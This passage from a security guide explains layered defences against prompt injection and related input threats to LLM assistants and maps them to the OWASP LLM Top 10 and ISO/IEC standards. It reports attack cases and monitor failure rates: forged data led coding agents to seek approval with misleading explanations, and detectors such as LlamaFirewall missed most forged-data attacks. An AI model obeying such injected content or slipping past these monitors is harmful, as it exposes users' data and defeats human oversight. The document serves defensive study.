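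Someone who can email an assistant can usually email it again, and repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack against the older Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been over 99%, so some situations evidently resist repeated attacks.

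Attackers who adapt to a particular defence still succeed against even the strongest models and defences, as *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) both found. OWASP's broader conclusion that the model layer alone cannot solve the problem under current architectures therefore still holds. The developers' figures show how much less often the other layers have to stop an attack. That reduction matters a great deal, but a 3% failure rate is too high for an assistant that can expose a user's mailbox.

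### Layer 2: input and output handling

The second layer cleans, filters and inspects what goes into the model and what comes out. Cleaning includes removing invisible characters and converting look-alike letters from other alphabets to a standard form. Detectors then look for manipulative instructions by matching patterns or by asking another language model to judge the text. According to OWASP, attackers will keep finding ways round these defences, and detectors miss attacks and raise false alarms.

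Attacks are rare, so false alarms matter more than a detector's accuracy suggests. If 100 of a million prompts are attacks, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts will flag 95 attacks and about 10,000 harmless prompts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless prompts | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than one alert in 100 is for a real attack. If the system blocks everything it flags, it rejects almost 10,000 legitimate prompts to stop 95 attacks. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would still leave about as many false alerts as true ones.

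Real detectors can do worse. On GPT-5.2, Choi and colleagues found that Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught 34.9% of the injected instructions and none of the forged data. In *AutoDojo* (2026), DeepSeek-v4-Pro kept the attack success rate below 10% on a fixed set of attacks without any defence. Adding the detector PIGuard stopped every attack in the set, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. In *AgentVisor* (2026), an agent based on the older GPT-4o completed only about 15% of its tasks under attack when a DeBERTa detector screened its input.

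INPUT SEGREGATION belongs to this layer. The application puts clear, hard-to-forge markers around untrusted text and tells the model to treat that text only as information. OWASP calls this a partial mitigation because the model can ignore the markers. *Beyond Instruction Override* measured small effects from spotlighting, a form of this control. Attack success fell from 23.2% to 22.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 11.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not fall for Kimi K2.5. Spotlighting did not reduce the number of ordinary tasks these models completed, so it is worth having, but it is too weak to rely on.

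### Layers 3 to 7: limiting the damage

The remaining layers are what OWASP calls blast radius control: they limit the harm on the assumption that some injections succeed.

**Human oversight (layer 3)** requires a person to approve selected critical actions. OWASP warns that it is slow and costly, that the person may lack context, and that people stop paying attention when almost every request is harmless. Even careful reviewers can fail. Choi and colleagues tricked three coding agents into merging malicious code without reviewing it. Each agent first asked the user for approval, but its explanation relied on forged data and made the merge look safe.

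**Automated oversight (layer 4)** uses software to spot suspicious behaviour, such as an email summariser trying to send a thousand emails. It reacts only once the behaviour has begun, and it has difficulty with forged data because the agent still appears to be doing what the user asked. LlamaFirewall AlignmentCheck, which compares an agent's actions with the user's request, let through 94 of the 108 forged-data attacks.

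**User-based least privilege (layer 5)** gives the agent only the rights of the person it serves. It prevents an employee's assistant from opening a colleague's mailbox. But people often have far more rights than the agent needs, and an attacker who controls the agent gets them all.

**Intent-based least privilege (layer 6)** narrows those rights to the task, so a summariser can read mail but not send it. But the developer doesn't always know the task in advance and may grant enough rights for the most demanding case. When several agents share a task, each may also receive rights that only one of them needs.

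**Just-in-time authorization (layer 7)** grants each agent only the rights its current step requires, and can withdraw them as soon as untrusted data arrives. OWASP lists no weakness for this layer, but someone has to write rules that fit each step. Progent, which checks every tool call against such rules, has a language model write them. Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. Choi and colleagues measured a much smaller loss on GPT-5.2, where completion of ordinary tasks fell from 86.5% to 81.4%.

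### The Rule of Two and CaMeL

OWASP also recommends a simple design rule for agents, the Agentic Rule of Two. A session should combine at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

A session that needs all three properties should run under human supervision. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta but also covers actions that leak nothing, such as deleting files. The rule is easy to check from a design document. However, a session with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an agent with no private data can post an attacker's message on a public site.

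CaMeL allows all three properties but controls how data moves between them. One model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model extracts values from the untrusted data but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, labels each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the labels against a policy before every tool call.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to send a supplier's latest invoice to the accounts department. The program has three steps: find the invoice, look up the department's address and send the message. Hidden instructions in the invoice cannot add a fourth step, because the planning model never reads the invoice. If the program took the address from the invoice, the address would be labelled untrusted, and the policy could block the message or require the employee's consent.

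Choi and colleagues tested CaMeL and other defences with GPT-5.2:

| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict version | 0% | 36.5% |

The strict version also tracks indirect influence, such as when an untrusted value decides which step comes next. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. The normal version let 23.1% of the attacks through, partly because a programming error dropped the labels from extracted values. CaMeL's developers reported a much smaller drop in completed tasks, from 84% without it to 77% with it, according to Narisetty and colleagues. The size of the drop evidently depends on the model and on how strict the policy is. CaMeL also does not protect the wording of an answer,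 so a poisoned document can still lead to a misleading summary.

*INFUSE* (2026) shows that controls outside the model do not always work better than training. It applied adaptations of CaMeL and Progent to five models, and neither clearly reduced attack success. Attack success was clearly lower with Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions. The result covers only those adaptations of CaMeL and Progent, but it means that an organisation has to test the permission rules it deploys.

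### Disclosure in output

Data that a model memorised in training is harder to control than data retrieved for the current prompt, because the model does not preserve the access rights of the original files. For retrieved data, the application can check those rights before adding the data to the prompt. This is safer than telling the model to keep the data secret, since a direct prompt injection can override that instruction.

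SENSITIVE OUTPUT HANDLING is the last check. Software scans the answer for personal data, passwords and similar material, then masks what it finds, blocks the answer or logs an alert. It can also compare long passages with an index of the training data to catch memorised text. These checks miss short or paraphrased passages, encoded data, and facts that are sensitive only in context. A filter for phone numbers could miss one spelled out in words. It would also block numbers the user may need, such as the one in a colleague's email signature.

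### Resource exhaustion

A long document takes more computation to read than a short one, and an agent can get caught in a loop of tool calls. With reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, even a short question can set off a very long calculation.

Suppose a supplier charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, reasoning tokens included, and a user may send 1,000 requests a day.

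| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost of one | Cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 500 | $0.007 | $7 |
| Long document, long answer | 100,000 | 50,000 | $0.70 | $700 |
| Short question, long reasoning | 200 | 50,000 | about $0.50 | about $500 |

With the same cap on requests, the bill could be $7 or $700. A limit on input length, which OWASP includes under DOS INPUT VALIDATION, stops the long document but not the short question. LIMIT RESOURCES covers the short question too, by capping what each input may use. With at most 4,000 input tokens and 1,200 output tokens, the worst case is $0.02 per request, or $20 a day.

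An agent may call the model many times for one request, so it also needs a cap on the whole session, covering tool calls and running time. OWASP requires the surrounding platform, not the agent, to enforce these limits. The limits will sometimes cut off an honest user with a long document, so the organisation should base them on measurements of normal use.

### Choosing and testing controls for Example B

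The email assistant in Example B has all three properties in the Rule of Two. The most effective change is to stop it from sending mail by itself. It should save a draft, which the mail program should send only when the employee clicks. The organisation must also prevent summaries from loading images or link previews from outside addresses, since these are less obvious ways for data to leave.

The approval screen should show the draft's actual recipients, attachments and text, not the assistant's description of them. It should highlight any recipient who is new to the conversation, so that the employee has one specific thing to check. Ordinary software should copy the sender and recipient fields from the mail server so that the model cannot misread them.

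Next, the organisation should restrict what the assistant can read. To draft a reply, it usually needs only the current conversation and any messages that the employee selects. This restriction limits what an attacker can extract and what the assistant can disclose by mistake. Scanning for passwords and account numbers also helps, but filtering out all personal data would make an email assistant useless.

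Marking incoming mail as untrusted takes little effort and is worth doing. A detector should not block mail outright, because with 50,000 incoming messages a day and a 1% false alarm rate, it would stop about 500 legitimate ones. Instead, the assistant can summarise a flagged message without access to the rest of the mailbox. Caps on message length, output and daily spending per employee address resource exhaustion.

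CaMeL's strict version would probably leave too many tasks unfinished to be worthwhile here. If the organisation later wants automatic replies, it could start with fixed texts, such as a meeting confirmation, that go only to the original sender and contain nothing else from the mailbox.

The organisation should then test the permissions and the complete assistant separately. To test the permissions, a tester assumes that the attacker already controls the model, then makes the tool calls the attacker would want, such as sending mail to an outside address, opening another employee's mailbox or loading an external image. The system should refuse all of these calls.

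To test the complete assistant, the organisation sets up a mailbox with invented secrets and sends it hostile messages. These should include visible and hidden instructions, several languages, attacks split across two emails, attacks triggered by a later request, forged data, and mail from a colleague's compromised account. The supplier's own results are no substitute because, as OWASP points out, conclusions about a model do not automatically apply to the application around it. A ready-made benchmark is not enough either, since Chang and colleagues found that nine of them together left 13% of the paired combinations of attack properties untested.

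The tester should record what data actually left the system, how many ordinary tasks the assistant completed and how many harmless messages the detector flagged. The test needs many attempts, because even if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%. When the supplier changes the model, the organisation has to repeat this test. The permission test should give the same result, because it does not depend on the model.

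## Mapping the category to the LLM Top 10 and ISO/IEC standards

An auditor or customer may want to know how these threats and controls relate to documents they already use, most likely OWASP's LLM Top 10 and the joint standards of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. The Top 10 and the standards serve different purposes.

| Document | Purpose | Can an organisation obtain a certificate? |
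|---|---|---|
| AI Exchange | Catalogue of threats and controls for all AI | No |
| LLM Top 10 | Ranked list that raises awareness of risks in applications built on large language models | No |
| ISO/IEC 27002 | General information security controls, with guidance | Only through ISO/IEC 27001, which lists the same controls |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for managing AI in an organisation | Yes |
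| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on security threats to AI | No |

OWASP describes the LLM Top 10 as intentionally incomplete. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* adds that the list is not a compliance framework, so a supplier's claim to "comply with the LLM Top 10" has no fixed meaning. For technical audits, OWASP recommends its AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a checklist with three verification levels. LRQA's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* describes AISVS as a set of testable requirements, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation set up a management system.

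### The LLM Top 10

OWASP's GenAI Security Project, which is separate from the AI Exchange, issued editions of the LLM Top 10 in 2023, 2025 and 2026. The latest came out on 3 August 2026, according to OWASP's download page (2026). Some sources give September because OWASP's press release (2026) is dated 2 September, but that release reported more than 10,000 downloads in the list's first 48 hours, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) described the new edition on 5 August.

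The 2026 ranking is the first to use data on real incidents. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of incidents at 6,639, while CyberSaint gives 7,714. The incident data counted for a quarter of the result and practitioners' votes for the rest, so a high rank mostly reflects expert opinion about LLM applications in general. It cannot replace an estimate of likelihood and impact for a particular system.

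The table shows the closest entry for each input threat. The 2026 numbers follow the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

| Threat in the Exchange | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | None | None | None |
| Direct and indirect prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| System prompt leakage (an example under direct prompt injection) | No separate entry | LLM07 | LLM08 |
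| Agent message structure manipulation | None | None | LLM01, in part |
| Disclosure in output | LLM06 | LLM02 | LLM02 |
| Model inversion and membership inference | LLM06 | LLM02 | LLM02 |
| Model exfiltration | LLM10 | LLM10 | LLM06 |
| AI resource exhaustion | LLM04 | LLM10 | LLM06 |

OWASP itself links prompt injection to LLM01; data disclosure, model inversion and membership inference to LLM02; and system prompt leakage to LLM08. LLM08, Hidden Context Exposure, now covers system prompts and any other hidden operational context. The entries in the other rows are matched by subject.

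An LLM Top 10 number without a year is ambiguous. LLM06 was Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023 and Excessive Agency in 2025, and it is now Unbounded Consumption. An audit report should give the year and the name of the entry.

Model theft had its own entry in the LLM Top 10 only in 2023. For the 2025 edition, OWASP widened the old denial-of-service entry into Unbounded Consumption, which also covers attacks that raise costs, as Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* explains. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* includes two forms of exfiltration: copying a model through its API and training another model on its answers. Unbounded Consumption moved to sixth place in 2026, so LLM06 is now the closest match for model theft.

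LLM06 covers both cost and copying, which can mislead an assessor. A spending cap limits the bill but does not stop a thief who spreads the copying over many accounts, as in the Anthropic case. An assessment of LLM06 should therefore report on the two risks separately.

Evasion probably has no entry in the LLM Top 10 because of the list's scope. Most evasion attacks target classifiers, and someone attacking a language model can usually achieve more with instructions than with carefully altered data. But language models also work as classifiers. In one of OWASP's examples of evasion, an attacker changes a few words to get an offensive message past a filter built on a large language model. If the organisation in Example A rebuilt its spam filter with a language model and checked it only against the LLM Top 10, it would miss its most important threat. OWASP's 2023 Machine Learning Security Top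 10 covers evasion as ML01, Input Manipulation Attack.

Agent message structure manipulation only partly fits LLM01, because forged data need not contain instructions. OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a better match, since it has an entry on insecure communication between agents.

Six of the ten entries for 2026 lie wholly or mostly outside input threats:

- Excessive Agency (LLM03) concerns what a model is able to do once something has gone wrong. It is not an attack, but blast radius control addresses it.
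- Supply chain risks (LLM04) and Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05) mostly arise before deployment.
- Misinformation (LLM07) covers false answers, which need no attacker.
- Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09) affect the stores from which an application retrieves text. Instructions hidden in such a store still count as indirect prompt injection.
- Improper Output Handling (LLM10) occurs when other software trusts the model's output, for example when a browser runs a script contained in an answer.

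Example B still needs LLM03 in its assessment, because the most effective change there was to take away the assistant's power to send mail.

### What the older ISO/IEC standards cover

OWASP adds notes on ISO/IEC standards to most of its controls. These are the notes for input threats as of August 2026:

| Control | OWASP's note |
|---|---|
| MONITOR USE | ISO/IEC 27002 controls 8.15 (logging) and 8.16 (monitoring) cover it fully, but without details of AI attacks. ISO/IEC 42001 B.6.2.6 covers it in general terms |
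| MODEL ACCESS CONTROL | ISO/IEC 27002 controls 5.3, 5.15, 5.16, 5.18 and 8.3 cover it fully |
| RATE LIMIT, DOS INPUT VALIDATION | No control in ISO/IEC 27002 |
| LIMIT RESOURCES | No control in ISO/IEC 27002 except monitoring |
| EVASION ROBUST MODEL | ISO/IEC TR 24029 covers the general robustness of neural networks, but not adversarial inputs explicitly |
| ANOMALOUS INPUT HANDLING, UNWANTED INPUT SERIES HANDLING, OBSCURE CONFIDENCE, EVASION INPUT HANDLING, TRAIN ADVERSARIAL, INPUT DISTORTION, ADVERSARIAL ROBUST DISTILLATION, SMALL MODEL, SENSITIVE OUTPUT HANDLING | Not covered yet |

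PROMPT INJECTION I/O HANDLING, INPUT SEGREGATION and MODEL WATERMARKING have no such note.

"Fully" overstates the coverage, because an organisation could satisfy 8.15 and 8.16 by keeping complete logs and reviewing them every week for failed logins, without ever looking for the small edits that reveal a search for an evasive message. The list for access control also omits ISO/IEC 27002's two controls on authentication, 5.17 and 8.5, although MODEL ACCESS CONTROL depends on authenticating users.

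The notes on rate and resource limits, by contrast, are a little too strict. Under control 8.6 of ISO/IEC 27002, on capacity management, organisations should monitor their use of resources and adjust it to current and expected needs. A cap that keeps a service running fits this control, so 8.6 partly covers both LIMIT RESOURCES and the use of RATE LIMIT against resource exhaustion.

RATE LIMIT is mainly meant here to slow attackers who experiment, which capacity management (8.6) does not do. A server with plenty of spare capacity can meet 8.6 while answering 10,000 probing queries an hour. An auditor could reasonably accept 8.6 for resource exhaustion, but not for evasion, inversion or exfiltration.

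ISO/IEC standards also partly cover SENSITIVE OUTPUT HANDLING. Control 8.12 of ISO/IEC 27002 concerns preventing data leaks, for example by scanning a model's answers for passwords. The control was not written for memorised or paraphrased training data, so it does not address this harder part of the problem.

For several controls without an ISO/IEC match, OWASP cites *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The cited recommendations are very general. For adversarial training, the recommendation is "Add some adversarial examples to the training dataset". A team could follow it by adding ten examples and get no measurable benefit.

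### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on security threats to AI, was first published after OWASP wrote those notes. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards register, gives the publication date as 14 October 2026. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* also gives October, and BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026) lists the British version. *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists the final draft for sale as a June edition.

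According to ISO27001security, the standard covers at least a dozen threats and spends about a page on each, explaining how it works, what harm it can do, and how to detect and mitigate it. The threats include evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model stealing, prompt injection and poisoning. Clause 6 covers the types of compromise, and Clause 7 covers mitigations and how they interact with threats and each other. Annex A maps attacks to the life cycle and assets of an AI system, and Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks.

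OWASP's "not covered yet" is therefore out of date for the main threats, though it may still be true of particular controls. For example, the published summaries do not show whether clause 7 includes OBSCURE CONFIDENCE or detection across a series of inputs. Until someone compares the full text with the Exchange, an audit table should mark such controls "check against ISO/IEC 27090, clause 7" rather than "covered" or "not covered".

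ISO27001security's list of threats omits resource exhaustion and agent message structure manipulation, but the list gives only examples. Annex B may well include resource exhaustion, since denial of service is a conventional attack. ISO27001security also criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely disregarding accidents. If that is right, the standard at best partly covers disclosure in output, because a model can reveal sensitive data in ordinary use.

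### The Exchange's part in the standards

OWASP reports that the Exchange contributed through an official liaison 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and 70 to prEN 18282, a draft European standard for the AI Act. SANS Institute's *SANS and OWASP Join Forces to Standardize AI Security Controls* (2025) also states that the content "feeds straight into" the relevant standards. According to SANS Institute, Rob van der Veer, who founded the Exchange, also works on ISO/IEC 27090 and co-edits the European standard.

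These accounts, which come from the Exchange and a partner organisation, make the Exchange's influence plausible, but a committee decides how much of a contribution to keep. The public scope of ISO/IEC 27090 does not credit the Exchange or identify passages taken from it. Many of the threats in both documents have the same names elsewhere in the field, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence. An organisation should therefore not present conformity with the Exchange as conformity with ISO/IEC 27090.

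The companion standard on privacy, ISO/IEC 27091, was still a draft in the latest available records. ISO27001security describes it as essentially complete, with national bodies due to vote before the end of February 2026 and publication likely that year. In mid-2026, ANSI listed the 2025 draft as the most recent version. The standard will matter most for inversion, membership inference and disclosure, but for now auditors can cite it only as a draft.

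OWASP also still lists prEN 18282 under its draft number. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks such as poisoning and adversarial examples, and the standard is meant to specify how. Following it will create a legal presumption of conformity only after the European Commission publishes a reference to the final version in the EU's Official Journal. A spam filter or an email assistant would not normally count as high-risk. A system that screens job applications generally would, so the hidden résumé text described earlier could also become a legal matter.

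### Finding further mappings

OpenCRE, an OWASP catalogue of common requirements, links standards and guidelines, and the Exchange draws references from it. For model inversion and membership inference, the references in OWASP's guide include LLM02:2026, two techniques in MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI), two sections of an ETSI document and an entry called "Oracle" in an ENISA table. An auditor can use these links to find where to read about a subject, but the linked documents do not necessarily require the same thing.

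The second resource is OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which maps 51 generative AI risks to controls in 25 frameworks, including ISO standards. It suits Example B better than Example A because it starts from generative AI, and Example A is a plain classifier.

### Audit rows for Examples A and B

The tables below use the controls chosen earlier for the two examples. OWASP supplies the clauses for monitoring and access control, and the other clauses are the closest matches by subject. "27090" refers to the guidance on that threat in ISO/IEC 27090, which the organisation still has to compare with its own controls.

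**Example A: spam filter**

| Threat | Control | Standard clause | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | TRAIN ADVERSARIAL; UNWANTED INPUT SERIES HANDLING | 27090; 27002 8.16 for monitoring | Share of spam prepared on three surrogates that gets through; share of legitimate mail blocked | Spammers may use other surrogates or other kinds of change |
| Model inversion | OBSCURE CONFIDENCE; SMALL MODEL; removal of sensitive mail | 27090 | Result of an inversion attack on the release | A better attack may recover more |
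| Membership inference | The same three controls | 27090 | Scores for training messages compared with scores for similar messages left out | Retraining makes the result obsolete |
| Model exfiltration | MODEL ACCESS CONTROL; MONITOR USE; contract terms | 27002 5.3, 5.15, 5.16, 5.18, 8.3, 8.15, 8.16; 27090 | Identity checks; investigated alerts; signed acceptance of the remaining risk | A customer can copy the filter through ordinary use |
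| AI resource exhaustion | RATE LIMIT; LIMIT RESOURCES | 27002 8.6, in part | Load test with oversized messages and many accounts | Many accounts may still exhaust the service together |

**Example B: email assistant**

| Threat | Control | Standard clause | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Drafts only; restricted reading; no external images | 27002 5.15 and 8.3 for permissions; 27090 | Refused calls in the permission test; data that left the test mailbox | An employee may approve a harmful draft, and a summary may mislead |
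| Direct prompt injection | No more rights than the employee; no secrets in the prompt | 27002 5.18 and 8.3; 27090 | List of permissions; review of the prompt | The assistant may still give unwanted answers |
| Agent message structure manipulation | Software copies sender and recipient fields from the mail server | No specific clause; check 27090 | Results of tests with forged emails | Other forged details may still deceive the model |
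| Disclosure in output | Restricted reading; SENSITIVE OUTPUT HANDLING | 27002 8.3 and 8.12 | Number of invented secrets that reach the wrong person | Scans miss paraphrased secrets |
| AI resource exhaustion | Caps on message length, output and daily spending | 27002 8.6, in part | Test requests that reach each cap | A cap may cut off a legitimate long message |

The supplier in Example B may hold an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certificate. This is useful evidence of how the supplier manages security or AI within the certificate's scope, but the customer cannot enter it in the evidence column for its own controls.

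### Why a mapped clause is not proof

An entry in the clause column means only that a standard covers the same subject as the control. The organisation may not have put the control in place, and even a working control may not stop the attack. Auditors and suppliers often mistake an entry for proof that the control is in place and stops the attack.

Suppose the assistant in Example B could still send mail on its own. Employees log in securely, the assistant has only their rights, and the mail server logs every message. An auditor could find ISO/IEC 27002 controls 5.15, 5.16, 5.18, 8.3, 8.15 and 8.16 all in order. But as OWASP puts it, "Authentication confirms identity, not intent", so an instruction in an attacker's email could still make the assistant forward a contract. The assistant would do this with a valid identity and valid rights, and the server would log the message accurately.

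The opposite mistake is to drop a control because there is no clause for it. The surrogate test in Example A has no counterpart in ISO/IEC 27002, but it gives the most direct evidence about that system's main threat.

Mapping still saves work, because a company that already has sound logging and access control can extend both to the model. The auditor then needs to record whether the clause is met and what the test found as separate findings. For indirect prompt injection in Example B, the first finding might be that the access restrictions meet control 8.3. The second would give the hostile-mail test results and the model version tested.
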